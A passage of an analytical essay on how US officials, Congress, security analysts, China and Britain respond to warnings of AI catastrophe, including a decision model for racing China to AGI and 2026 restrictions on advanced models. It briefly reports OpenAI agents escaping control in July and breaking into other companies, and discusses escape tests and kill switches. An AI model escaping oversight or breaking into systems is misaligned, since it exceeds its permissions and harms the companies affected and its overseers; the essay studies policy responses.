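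There is some evidence for a race to AGI as well. The Special Competitive Studies Project named two Chinese national programmes that openly aim at AGI, and noted that the US had no national programme of that name. Harris and Harris pointed to a trillion-yuan AI investment announced in January 2025, and to reports that the AI company DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports to stop them travelling. They valued the investment at $275 billion, twice its value at the official exchange rate, by adjusting for China's lower prices. The adjustment is fair for Chinese engineers and buildings, but it overstates what the money would buy in imported chips, which don't cost less for Chinese buyers.

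Most of this evidence fits either account. A government that wanted AI in every factory would also build data centres and guard its best engineers. Signs of a race for AGI in particular would include the state merging rival laboratories, or diverting scarce chips from other models to a single enormous one. The commission reported the reverse, with about 50 Chinese companies developing models by June 2024. Baidu's chief executive complained that there were too many of them and that they were wasting computing power.

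China's aims may also have changed since 2024, perhaps partly because of American plans. Harris and Harris expected a US project to make China accelerate, though they thought China was already going about as fast as it could. If they are wrong about China's pace, proposals for a race could turn China into the rival it is assumed to be.

### Whether the winner could control it

A bomb has no goals and stays where its owner puts it, so comparing AGI to one leaves out the central claim of AGI warnings, that the system itself might act against its makers. Harris and Harris borrowed ideas from the nuclear chain of command, such as requiring several people to approve major decisions, but observed that a launch officer chooses only where to aim and whether to fire, while someone instructing an AI can ask for nearly anything. They also thought that a true superintelligence with its own goals probably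 couldn't be contained for long.

A simple model shows when it is rational to believe in a 50% chance of losing control of AGI and still want to race to build it. Suppose an official scores the outcomes as follows, with invented numbers: +10 if the US builds AGI and controls it, −10 if China does, 0 if nobody builds it, and −100 if whoever builds it loses control. Let *p* be the chance that the builder loses control, and *q* the chance that China builds AGI if the US holds back.

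value of racing = 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*

value of holding back = *q* × [−10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*]

If China is certain to build AGI, *q* is 1 and racing is better by 20(1 − *p*), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Catastrophe is equally likely either way, so it cancels out, much as extinction cancels out of an investor's choice between a share and a bond. If China might not build AGI, the danger matters a great deal.

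| Chance that the builder loses control | Racing is better only if the chance of China building AGI anyway exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 95% |

An official whose estimate of the risk is near the bottom of the researchers' range could support a race on slight evidence that China would build AGI if America didn't, while one near the top would need to be almost sure of it. The commission had little to offer on this question because its evidence concerned China's progress in AI generally. An agreement that China could verify and would keep is a way to lower *q*, so the case for a treaty and the case for a race both depend partly on *q*.

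The model also assumes that haste adds no danger, which hardly anyone in this debate believes. Suppose China would certainly build AGI and would run a 40% risk of losing control. If an American sprint raised that risk to 51%, holding back would be slightly better. Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a long lead has time to slow down. That works only if the country's leaders believe in the lead and are willing to give some of it up, and his own example of the three-month delay suggests how hard they would find that.

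### Whether the warnings caused the race talk

Rivalry over AI is older than the warnings that began in 2023, and officials didn't need to hear about superintelligence to want an advantage over China. China's AI plan dates from 2017. By 2019, researchers testing messages about an AI arms race were telling participants that analysts thought one was beginning. The US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, seven months before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

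The commission's chapter allows a rough comparison because it also covers quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, which prompt far fewer warnings of human extinction. For quantum technology, the commission recommended federal investment at every stage, from basic research to sales. So rivalry alone was enough for it to propose an ambitious industrial policy. But it recommended a Manhattan Project only for AGI, perhaps because of the technology's expected power rather than its danger.

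The sources that officials relied on support the same conclusion. The Special Competitive Studies Project told the president in a memo that the next level of AGI was expected within the year, citing a blog post by Altman. The memo included the AI industry's forecast of how capable AI would become, but not the fear that nobody could control it, which Altman had expressed in 2015.

The warnings did more to strengthen the case for a state project made by Aschenbrenner and by Harris and Harris, who all listed the difficulty of controlling superintelligence among their reasons. Harris and Harris write that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner made the idea famous. The commission adopted the idea five months after his essays appeared, which suggests that they may have influenced it. But Kuiken, who proposed the idea to the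 other commissioners, did not mention Aschenbrenner in his interview with Axios, and the commission attributed its chapter to a February 2024 hearing, consultations with experts and published research.

The drafts of the commission's recommendation would be better evidence than any of this. If Kuiken or his staff began with general competition with China and added AGI late, people like Aschenbrenner mostly gave a name to something the commission already wanted. If the proposal began with superintelligence and the commissioners looked for evidence about China afterwards, the essays probably changed what the commission asked Congress to do.

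## How governments and security agencies act on warnings

The commission's Manhattan Project remained a recommendation, but in 2026 the US government began deciding who could use the most powerful AI models. These decisions are better evidence of officials' priorities than reports are, because companies lost sales and agencies lost useful tools as a result. They show only indirectly how officials react to catastrophe warnings, since officials rarely mentioned extinction or a loss of human control. Most worried about AI that spies and criminals could use today to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

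### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first clash was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that this refusal created unacceptable operational uncertainty, as Mills (2026) reports in *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*. Anthropic sued in March, after Trump ordered federal agencies in February to drop its technology and the company was designated a supply-chain risk.

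Two courts then disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in Northern California, struck down Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not order other agencies to drop Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

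A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) says the central point is that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

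In the Pentagon's account, the danger was a supplier that might refuse its requests. Its officials wanted a powerful tool without conditions, which is closest to hearing the warnings as a sign of opportunity. In Lin's account, the officials were punishing a critic, a motive that fits none of the three ways of hearing warnings. In neither account were they restraining AI because it is dangerous, and Anthropic, not the Pentagon, was asking for restraint.

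### The agency that kept the model

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, kept using Anthropic's technology. In early June, just over three months after Trump's order, it was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

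ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives the NSA's reasons for wanting to keep Mythos. Senior officials argued that weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder to find and fix without it. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting the model down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

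The NSA's officials heard the warnings as a matter of both danger and rivalry, and it is hard to see how they could have separated the two. A model that finds security holes in American networks can also find them in Chinese ones. Someone who has seen this knows how much harm the model could do if others had it, and how much they would lose by giving it up.

The Pentagon couldn't keep to its own ban either. In mid-July the Air Force told many of its biggest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month, it told them to disregard the instruction for now.

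### The June restrictions

Between May and August, the White House moved from refusing to regulate AI models to controlling who could use them.

| When (2026) | What officials did | The concern behind it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump delayed an order that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases | Keeping the lead over China |
| A few weeks later | He signed a slimmer order that barred mandatory licensing | – |
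| June | The government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A vulnerability that Amazon had reported |
| Late June | The White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 | National security |
| Early August | Officials told AI companies that the government would review new models | Biological weapons, and break-ins to classified systems and nuclear communications |

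*The first three rows draw on Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* and the fourth on Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.*

The export controls barred foreign nationals from the two models, even those living in the US. Some of the people who had built Mythos lost access to it. In practice Anthropic suspended both models, and the consultancy Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That same week, the US and its closest intelligence partners, known as the Five Eyes, warned that the most advanced AI could speed up both cyberattacks and the defence against them.

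Officials acted after Amazon, which competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, reported the vulnerability. They took the report to Anthropic's leaders and felt brushed off, according to Axios. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* suggested another reason, that officials had seen what the model could do to their own networks. Either way, a specific technical finding prompted officials to act within weeks of deciding that even voluntary reporting was too risky for America's lead.

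Fear of a rival readily explains an export control, which keeps a technology from foreigners and leaves it with Americans. It explains less well why officials asked OpenAI for a staged release, which also delays American customers and which no one could impose on a Chinese company. Those officials must have thought some danger serious enough to justify giving up part of the American lead.

The restrictions also worked against American dominance. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the risk of relying too heavily on particular models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. But he thought no other country was close enough to America in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

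Restrictions eased quickly. By the end of June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and a limited group of users had regained access to Mythos.

### "By a lot"

In a June interview, Axios asked Trump whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security. He answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe". He wouldn't rule out using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. But he didn't want to shut the company down, because the US was beating China "by a lot", and he thought the good in AI far outweighed the bad.

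Trump heard rivalry and opportunity here, and treated danger as a fault to find and fix. His reasoning is odd, because a country with a large lead can slow down without being overtaken, which is how Aschenbrenner had hoped an American government would use its lead. The fear of being overtaken only makes sense if the lead is small. American experts quoted in the Times report put the American lead at six months or less for the best models.

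### After the July escape

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was the closest thing to a test of how officials respond to a loss of control. Within days, Trump raised the possibility of further controls. By mid-August, the Times reported, he had shown no recent concern about agents that escape or break into companies on their own, and hadn't explained what he wanted from talks on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping.

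The August review of new models came after the July incident, but it extended the June restrictions and may have happened anyway. Its stated purpose was to make sure that nobody could use a model to build biological weapons or break into the most sensitive government systems. Officials listed only these misuses by people and left out the risk of an AI acting against the people running it, which is what had happened in July.

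The review also exempted open models, which anyone can download and modify, and which include many of the best Chinese models. An executive whose company had been through the briefing said the exemption made no sense, because open models could be just as dangerous. Officials may have had no way to enforce a rule on a model that was already public. But if a review covers only the companies officials can reach, a determined attacker can still use a model it doesn't cover.

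### The answer to the slowdown proposal

Trump responded to Amodei's slowdown essay on 13 September, the day after it came out. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins".

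Trump mostly rejected the warning, so he was not drawing a conclusion about China from it. He had been saying for months that he wanted to beat China, so the warning seems to have changed little in his thinking. His economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, was more receptive and expected officials responsible for cyber and technology policy to meet that week to discuss what to do.

### David Sacks

David Sacks, an AI investor, was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He has consistently criticized the warnings. When Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about "appropriate fear" of AI in October 2025, Sacks accused the company of a strategy of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to suit oneself, usually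 at the expense of smaller competitors. In January 2026 he told an audience that America could lose the AI race through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

In June Sacks opposed the restrictions on new models, and in July he found support for his position in Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at lower cost. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his reaction to bans on data centres and proposals for federal approval of models: "This is how you lose the AI race." He argued that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. About five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block models that failed independent safety tests.

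According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, the former czar responded to the September proposal by telling the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the ones setting the pace. He wrote that if they didn't want superintelligence built, the easiest course was to "agree not to build it". He objected to their requests to the government for an official approval process and an exemption from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". In his view, product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, already disciplines them.

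These two positions are hard to reconcile. If slowing down would let China win the race, it would do so whether a regulator ordered it or the companies chose it. Sacks may not have believed the companies would slow down, and was daring them to act on their own warnings. Or he may have cared more about keeping the state out of the industry than about the race. On either reading, rivalry with China mattered less to him than his July remarks suggest.

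Liability also works better for some dangers than for others. A company that expects to pay for a data breach has a reason to prevent it. But no court can award damages after extinction, and the threat of lawsuits, like that of a falling share price, adds little pressure once a disaster would be big enough to bankrupt the company. Sacks's remedy makes sense to someone who thinks AI's risks are like those of other products. He told CBS on 14 September that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

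By contrast, his call to pause Anthropic's share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims suggests that he took them seriously, since investors would want to know if they were true. The call also fits his long-standing accusation that the company exaggerates to gain an advantage, because an investigation that found nothing would embarrass Anthropic while it was raising money.

### What security commentators made of it

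Not everyone who writes about security for a living responded to the warnings by citing China. Martin, who used to help screen foreign investment for national security risks at the US Treasury, traced the alarm to OpenAI's loss of control in July and to Anthropic's report that users had tried to get Claude's help with research useful for biological weapons. Martin doubted that an indefinite pause was practical, because many in the industry assume that someone will eventually invent whatever is possible. He thought the purpose of a slower pace was to delay development just enough to put safeguards in place. He also emphasized the economic stakes, noting that AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay and that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a costly decision by these companies would affect the whole economy.

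In *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, had earlier described AI as a race with "generational consequences", over how societies think, work and make decisions rather than over one superweapon. In its response to the September proposal, *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), its experts assessed the risk to the human race as well as the position of the US and China. Two articles can't establish a trend, but the warnings had at least led an institution that usually discusses national power to consider human survival.

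In July the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, held to the older view that a country will need its own cutting-edge AI to be a great power, for both economic and military reasons. It was sceptical of the international rules that China had proposed.

### A new missile gap?

Vagle (2026) disputes the main objection to slowing American AI development, which is that China would then "win the AI race". In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, published in the security journal Just Security on 6 October, he argues that people who make this objection have misread what Beijing is capable of. The title refers to the Soviet lead in long-range missiles that American politicians wrongly feared in the late 1950s.

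The comparison works better for chips than for models. The experts in the Times report thought China was probably years behind in making the advanced semiconductors that AI needs. For models the gap is small, and in places it may have closed. Axios reported in June that two separate security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones on cybersecurity, and Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later. Americans in the 1950s had to guess at missiles they could not see, but anyone can test a model that a Chinese company sells. American officials could still be badly wrong about models that China keeps secret.

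A small lead doesn't settle the argument, because the effect of slowing down also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. Measure the lead in months of full-speed progress. If American companies slow to half speed and Chinese ones keep going at full speed, then:

time until China catches up = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months

In September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. If that is how Chinese companies keep up, they would have less to copy from a slower American industry. Suppose their own pace fell to 80%:

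time until China catches up = 6 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 20 months

These speeds are invented, but they show that the agencies' complaint about copying weakens the case against a slowdown. They also show a limit of Vagle's argument, which is that the US can slow down for perhaps a year or two before it has to speed up again or accept a Chinese lead, unless China slows down too.

Like Vagle, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* questions the idea of a race, arguing that it may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities and that it has damaged cooperation. The officials who answered the AI workers' call for a slower pace with "What about China?" feared losing the six-month lead they believed they had. Even if they were right about the size of the lead, they could have been wrong about what China would do with the extra time.

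### What Chinese officials have said

Amodei's September essay contained both a warning and an argument for rivalry with China. He wrote that America and every other country would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, and that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

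Chinese officials responded mainly to those requests. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The commerce ministry had already dismissed the distillation accusation as groundless and accused the US of seeking to monopolize the AI industry.

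The same officials also speak about danger. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called in an article for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In private, some Chinese officials have talked about arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former official on the US National Security Council, told the Times that China would not engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence but appeared more interested in AI. He thought this was because Chinese officials saw a gap that might favour America. If he is right, their interest in restraint comes from rivalry, because the side that is behind gains most from a limit on both.

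Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explained why Amodei's combination of policies is hard to sell. If the US wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it the most advanced computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

The chip controls may have begun partly as a safety idea. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to two sources, one of which is compute governance, the proposal to control AI development by restricting the hardware it needs. People working on AI alignment did much to popularise the idea that AI could be controlled through computing power. Policymakers in Washington gradually settled on China as the most important target. Officials therefore applied to China a tool meant to restrain AI development everywhere, without necessarily sharing the fear that motivated it.

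### Britain's call for human control

The British government has put the danger of losing control of AI at the centre of its public position. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure, independent checks and beneficial uses.

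These words have committed Britain to little so far. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Britain would also give up less than the US by accepting a worldwide limit, since American companies own most of the leading models. Still, Burnham is the clearest case of a head of government taking a catastrophe warning as a reason for restraint, which a country could hardly pursue alone.

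### The cryptography findings

In early December American officials faced unexploited weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about the weaknesses, which their models had discovered. The NSA asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

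The NSA asked for a halt to research rather than a race, which suggests that it saw a danger. But the NSA also breaks codes, and a small team working with the agency would give it early access to any new method of attack. The request would make sense to an official who wanted to protect American banks, read foreign messages, or do both.

Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop attacks, but they did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She argued that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her point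 is a version of "What about China?" applied to defence: if others will find the weaknesses anyway, the safest course is to find them first and fix them.

### Which officials hear rivalry

Within a few months, the US government delayed an American model while Chinese companies carried on, and let the NSA keep a model that the government thought too risky for foreigners and some of the model's own makers. Neither rivalry nor fear of the danger explains both decisions on its own. They make most sense if officials thought of AI as a weapon, to deny to enemies and keep for themselves. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, came close to saying this when he described AI's capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

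That view treats AI as both a danger and a matter of rivalry, but the only danger it covers is AI in the wrong hands. Owning a system doesn't protect a country that can't control it. Officials have accepted some delay to prevent misuse, but nothing they did in 2026 was clearly a response to the possibility of an American model escaping American control. Even after a real escape, they checked models for what an enemy could do with them.

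The claim that security officials hear the warnings in terms of rivalry is therefore most accurate for Trump, who put the lead over China ahead of nearly every warning. However, he mostly dismissed the warnings, and they did not persuade him to race. The claim fits Sacks less well, because he was willing to let the companies slow down as long as the government took no part. NSA officials saw the same capability as both a danger and a matter of rivalry. The claim is wrong about Burnham, and public statements can't show whether it is true of the Chinese government, because China's rivals asked it to accept both restraint and restrictions in the same essay.

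The best evidence of how officials understand the warnings would be a decision that forces them to choose between the US lead in AI and protection from catastrophe. An agreement with China to slow both countries' most advanced models, with inspections, would reduce the US lead but protect the country from an uncontrolled AI built by either side. An official who refused it even with reliable inspections would be treating the warnings as a matter of rivalry with China, while one who refused because the inspections were weak might fear the danger as much as Coxon does.

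## How US legislators respond to warnings, from the 2023 hearings onwards

Since May 2023, members of Congress have heard warnings of AI catastrophe from the people who build the technology, often in public and under oath. In the first hearings, senators took the warnings seriously but usually recast them as familiar problems, such as lost jobs, election lies and the power of large companies. By 2025 the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee talked mainly about beating China. In 2026 members of both parties proposed laws for the most powerful AI models, but Congress had passed none by early December.

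### Altman's warning becomes a question about jobs

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Thirteen senators questioned the three witnesses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

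The chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman had meant human extinction, not jobs. The blog post Blumenthal was quoting, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), compares AI with an engineered virus, which Altman thought was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human.

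Altman didn't correct Blumenthal for misreading his warning as one about jobs. He answered the question about jobs and said he was optimistic about the work people would do in future. Marcus then told the subcommittee that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. When Blumenthal invited him to reply, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which could happen in many ways. He didn't mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about it.

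Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or "more like the atom bomb". Altman hoped for a "printing press moment". Both of Hawley's comparisons are to inventions that do nothing unless people use them. Near the end, Hawley listed the harms he had noted, which were lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections, and asked, "Did I miss anything?" His list covered generative AI "even in its current form", which partly explains why it left out human extinction.

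In the first round of questions, only John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised the idea of AI killing everyone in his own words. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress don't understand AI, that they might regulate it anyway and damage it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill us all. He then asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed an agency that licenses powerful models, independent audits, and safety tests, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape. That test addresses a danger from the AI system itself, while Kennedy had described a danger from the people using it.

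Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licences mainly because of AGI, and that the models available then didn't need them. She agreed that AGI could do major harm.

Senators of both parties kept comparing AI to social media. Blumenthal, Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham and Chris Coons all wanted to avoid repeating the mistakes Congress had made with it. Security officials who compare AI to the Manhattan Project recall a government that succeeded by moving faster than an enemy, but these senators thought the government had failed by leaving companies alone, which made them keener on early rules. Graham, a South Carolina Republican, wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, as the nuclear regulator does for power plants. When Montgomery resisted a new agency, he told her he couldn't understand how she thought the country could do without one.

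### Pandemics, Taiwan and country music

The subcommittee heard much blunter warnings on 25 July 2023, from Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Only five senators attended, on a day when many were flying back to Washington. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), Amodei expected that within two or three years AI could supply the missing steps in making biological weapons. He told the senators to aim for safeguards by 2025 or 2026. Bengio thought good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. Russell wanted a compulsory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. About three years later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies.

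Blumenthal had changed his emphasis since May. He now described a superhuman AI that could "develop a pandemic virus" on its own, or decide to poison Washington's water supply. He said people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept using the word "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control held their attention however much he told them about cures for diseases. Experts and voters had apparently both influenced him. But he still saw job losses as one of the worst nightmares, telling the hearing that "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs".

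Blumenthal wanted an agency that would both license risky AI and research ways to counter it. He dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

Hawley's "true nightmare" was AI in the hands of two or three corporations that act like governments. He asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, and then about national security, a subject Amodei had already raised. Amodei's first recommendation was to protect the supply of chips and other equipment, because a secure lead would give America "breathing room" to impose strict safety standards without falling behind its adversaries. Hawley asked what would happen to AI production if China invaded Taiwan, where companies make many of the chips, but he did not mention Amodei's reason for wanting a lead.

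Russell, who had visited China's main AGI institutions a month earlier, also told the senators that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from China, as Chinese developers were mostly building weaker copies of American systems. Blumenthal joked that it was hard to build a superhuman thinking machine without allowing humans to think, and moved on.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake election videos and scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee talked about musicians, including the country singer Martina McBride, who had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before a song by a woman appeared.

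### Sorting the replies

The senators' replies to the warnings at the two hearings fall into four groups. Three are the reactions people generally have, including seeing an opportunity, though for a senator that means something worth promoting rather than owning. The fourth is translation, where the senator treats the warning as being about a familiar issue.

| Reply | Example | Short quotation | What the senator wanted |
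|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Blumenthal, July | "develop a pandemic virus" | Licences, testing and research on countermeasures |
| Opportunity | Alex Padilla, May | "facilitate positive AI innovation" | Wider benefits and less bias, including in languages other than English |
| Rivalry | Hawley, July | "strategic decoupling efforts" | An AI supply chain that doesn't depend on China |
| Translation | Blumenthal, May | "the effect on jobs" | Training and help for displaced workers |

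Blumenthal appears twice because the grouping is by remark, not by person. The examples disprove the claim that elites hear only opportunity and rivalry. Translation was the most common reply, but an exact count would be unreliable because many remarks fit more than one group. Graham's comparison with nuclear plants, for instance, could belong under danger or translation. Reliable numbers would require at least two people to sort the transcripts independently and compare results.

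The sorting can't show what senators believed, because each had about seven minutes to ask questions in public, and some knew more than their questions suggested. Blumenthal had talked privately with Altman before the May hearing, and near its end he said the danger from more capable AI might be closer than many people realised.

The warnings did not necessarily cause the senators' replies. Klobuchar chaired the committee responsible for election law and would probably have asked about elections no matter who was testifying. A subcommittee on privacy and technology also attracts senators who care about those subjects, and even among them, few attended the July hearing.

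Translating a warning of extinction into one about more familiar harms doesn't always weaken the response, because senators worried about either election lies or extinction can support independent tests before release. But it can lead legislators to the wrong remedy. In May 2023, Hawley proposed letting people sue AI companies. He and Blumenthal then introduced a bill to deny those companies the legal shield that protects social media platforms from lawsuits over users' posts. A right to sue would help someone harmed by a cloned voice or bad medical advice, but it would not remedy extinction.

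The two senators announced a broader framework in September 2023. At the next hearing, Blumenthal said that there would be regulation and that the only question was "how soon and what" (Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*).

### A closed forum on doomsday

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought committee hearings were too slow for AI. He instead set up a series of meetings between senators and outside experts (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). The meetings were closed, so the public evidence consists mostly of written statements and Schumer's summaries.

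The eighth meeting, on 6 December 2023, was about long-term risks and how to prevent "doomsday scenarios". Schumer planned to spend an hour on the risks and an hour on solutions (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). The guests disagreed much more than the witnesses in July had. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office, lists Bengio and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, alongside Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, told the senators about "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" (Ng, 2023, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that people often claim a new technology has escaped human control and could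 destroy humanity. Omaar argued in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that policymakers should be clear-eyed about such "grandiose, uncertain claims".

Afterwards Schumer told reporters that the panel had been calmer than many AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. The difference probably reflects who was invited as much as the evidence. A senator who attended both events would have heard three alarmed scientists at the July hearing and a divided panel at the forum.

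In his closing statement, Schumer (2023) called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology", with great promise if people manage it well and both immediate and long-term risks if they don't. He also thought competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer under certain conditions. At the July hearing, Bengio had given nearly the opposite advice about the most powerful models, arguing that publishing them would give every bad actor access.

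That afternoon the same senators hosted a forum on national security, which reached more concrete conclusions. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) reported agreement that American leadership in AI was a competitive advantage and that keeping it would take "robust investments" in the defence AI industry.

### From the roadmap to the race

In May 2024, Schumer and the three senators who had hosted the forums with him published a roadmap for AI policy as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They named "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that had led them to start work. Their most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. They left it to the Senate's committees to write any laws.

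Russell had given the July hearing a figure that puts this sum in perspective. He estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI start-ups, so the roadmap's annual budget would have matched a little over three months of private spending:

$32 billion ÷ $10 billion a month = 3.2 months

Russell concluded that no government agency could keep up with AI companies. He wanted the government to force unsafe systems off the market, so that companies would have to spend their own money on safety. But senators can agree on research funding more easily than on compulsory recalls, because those worried about AI and those worried about China can both support it.

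Congress has not passed a binding safety law for advanced AI since the 2023 hearings. In November 2024 its advisory commission on China instead recommended a race to AGI. Kuiken, the commissioner behind the idea, said the US would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024).

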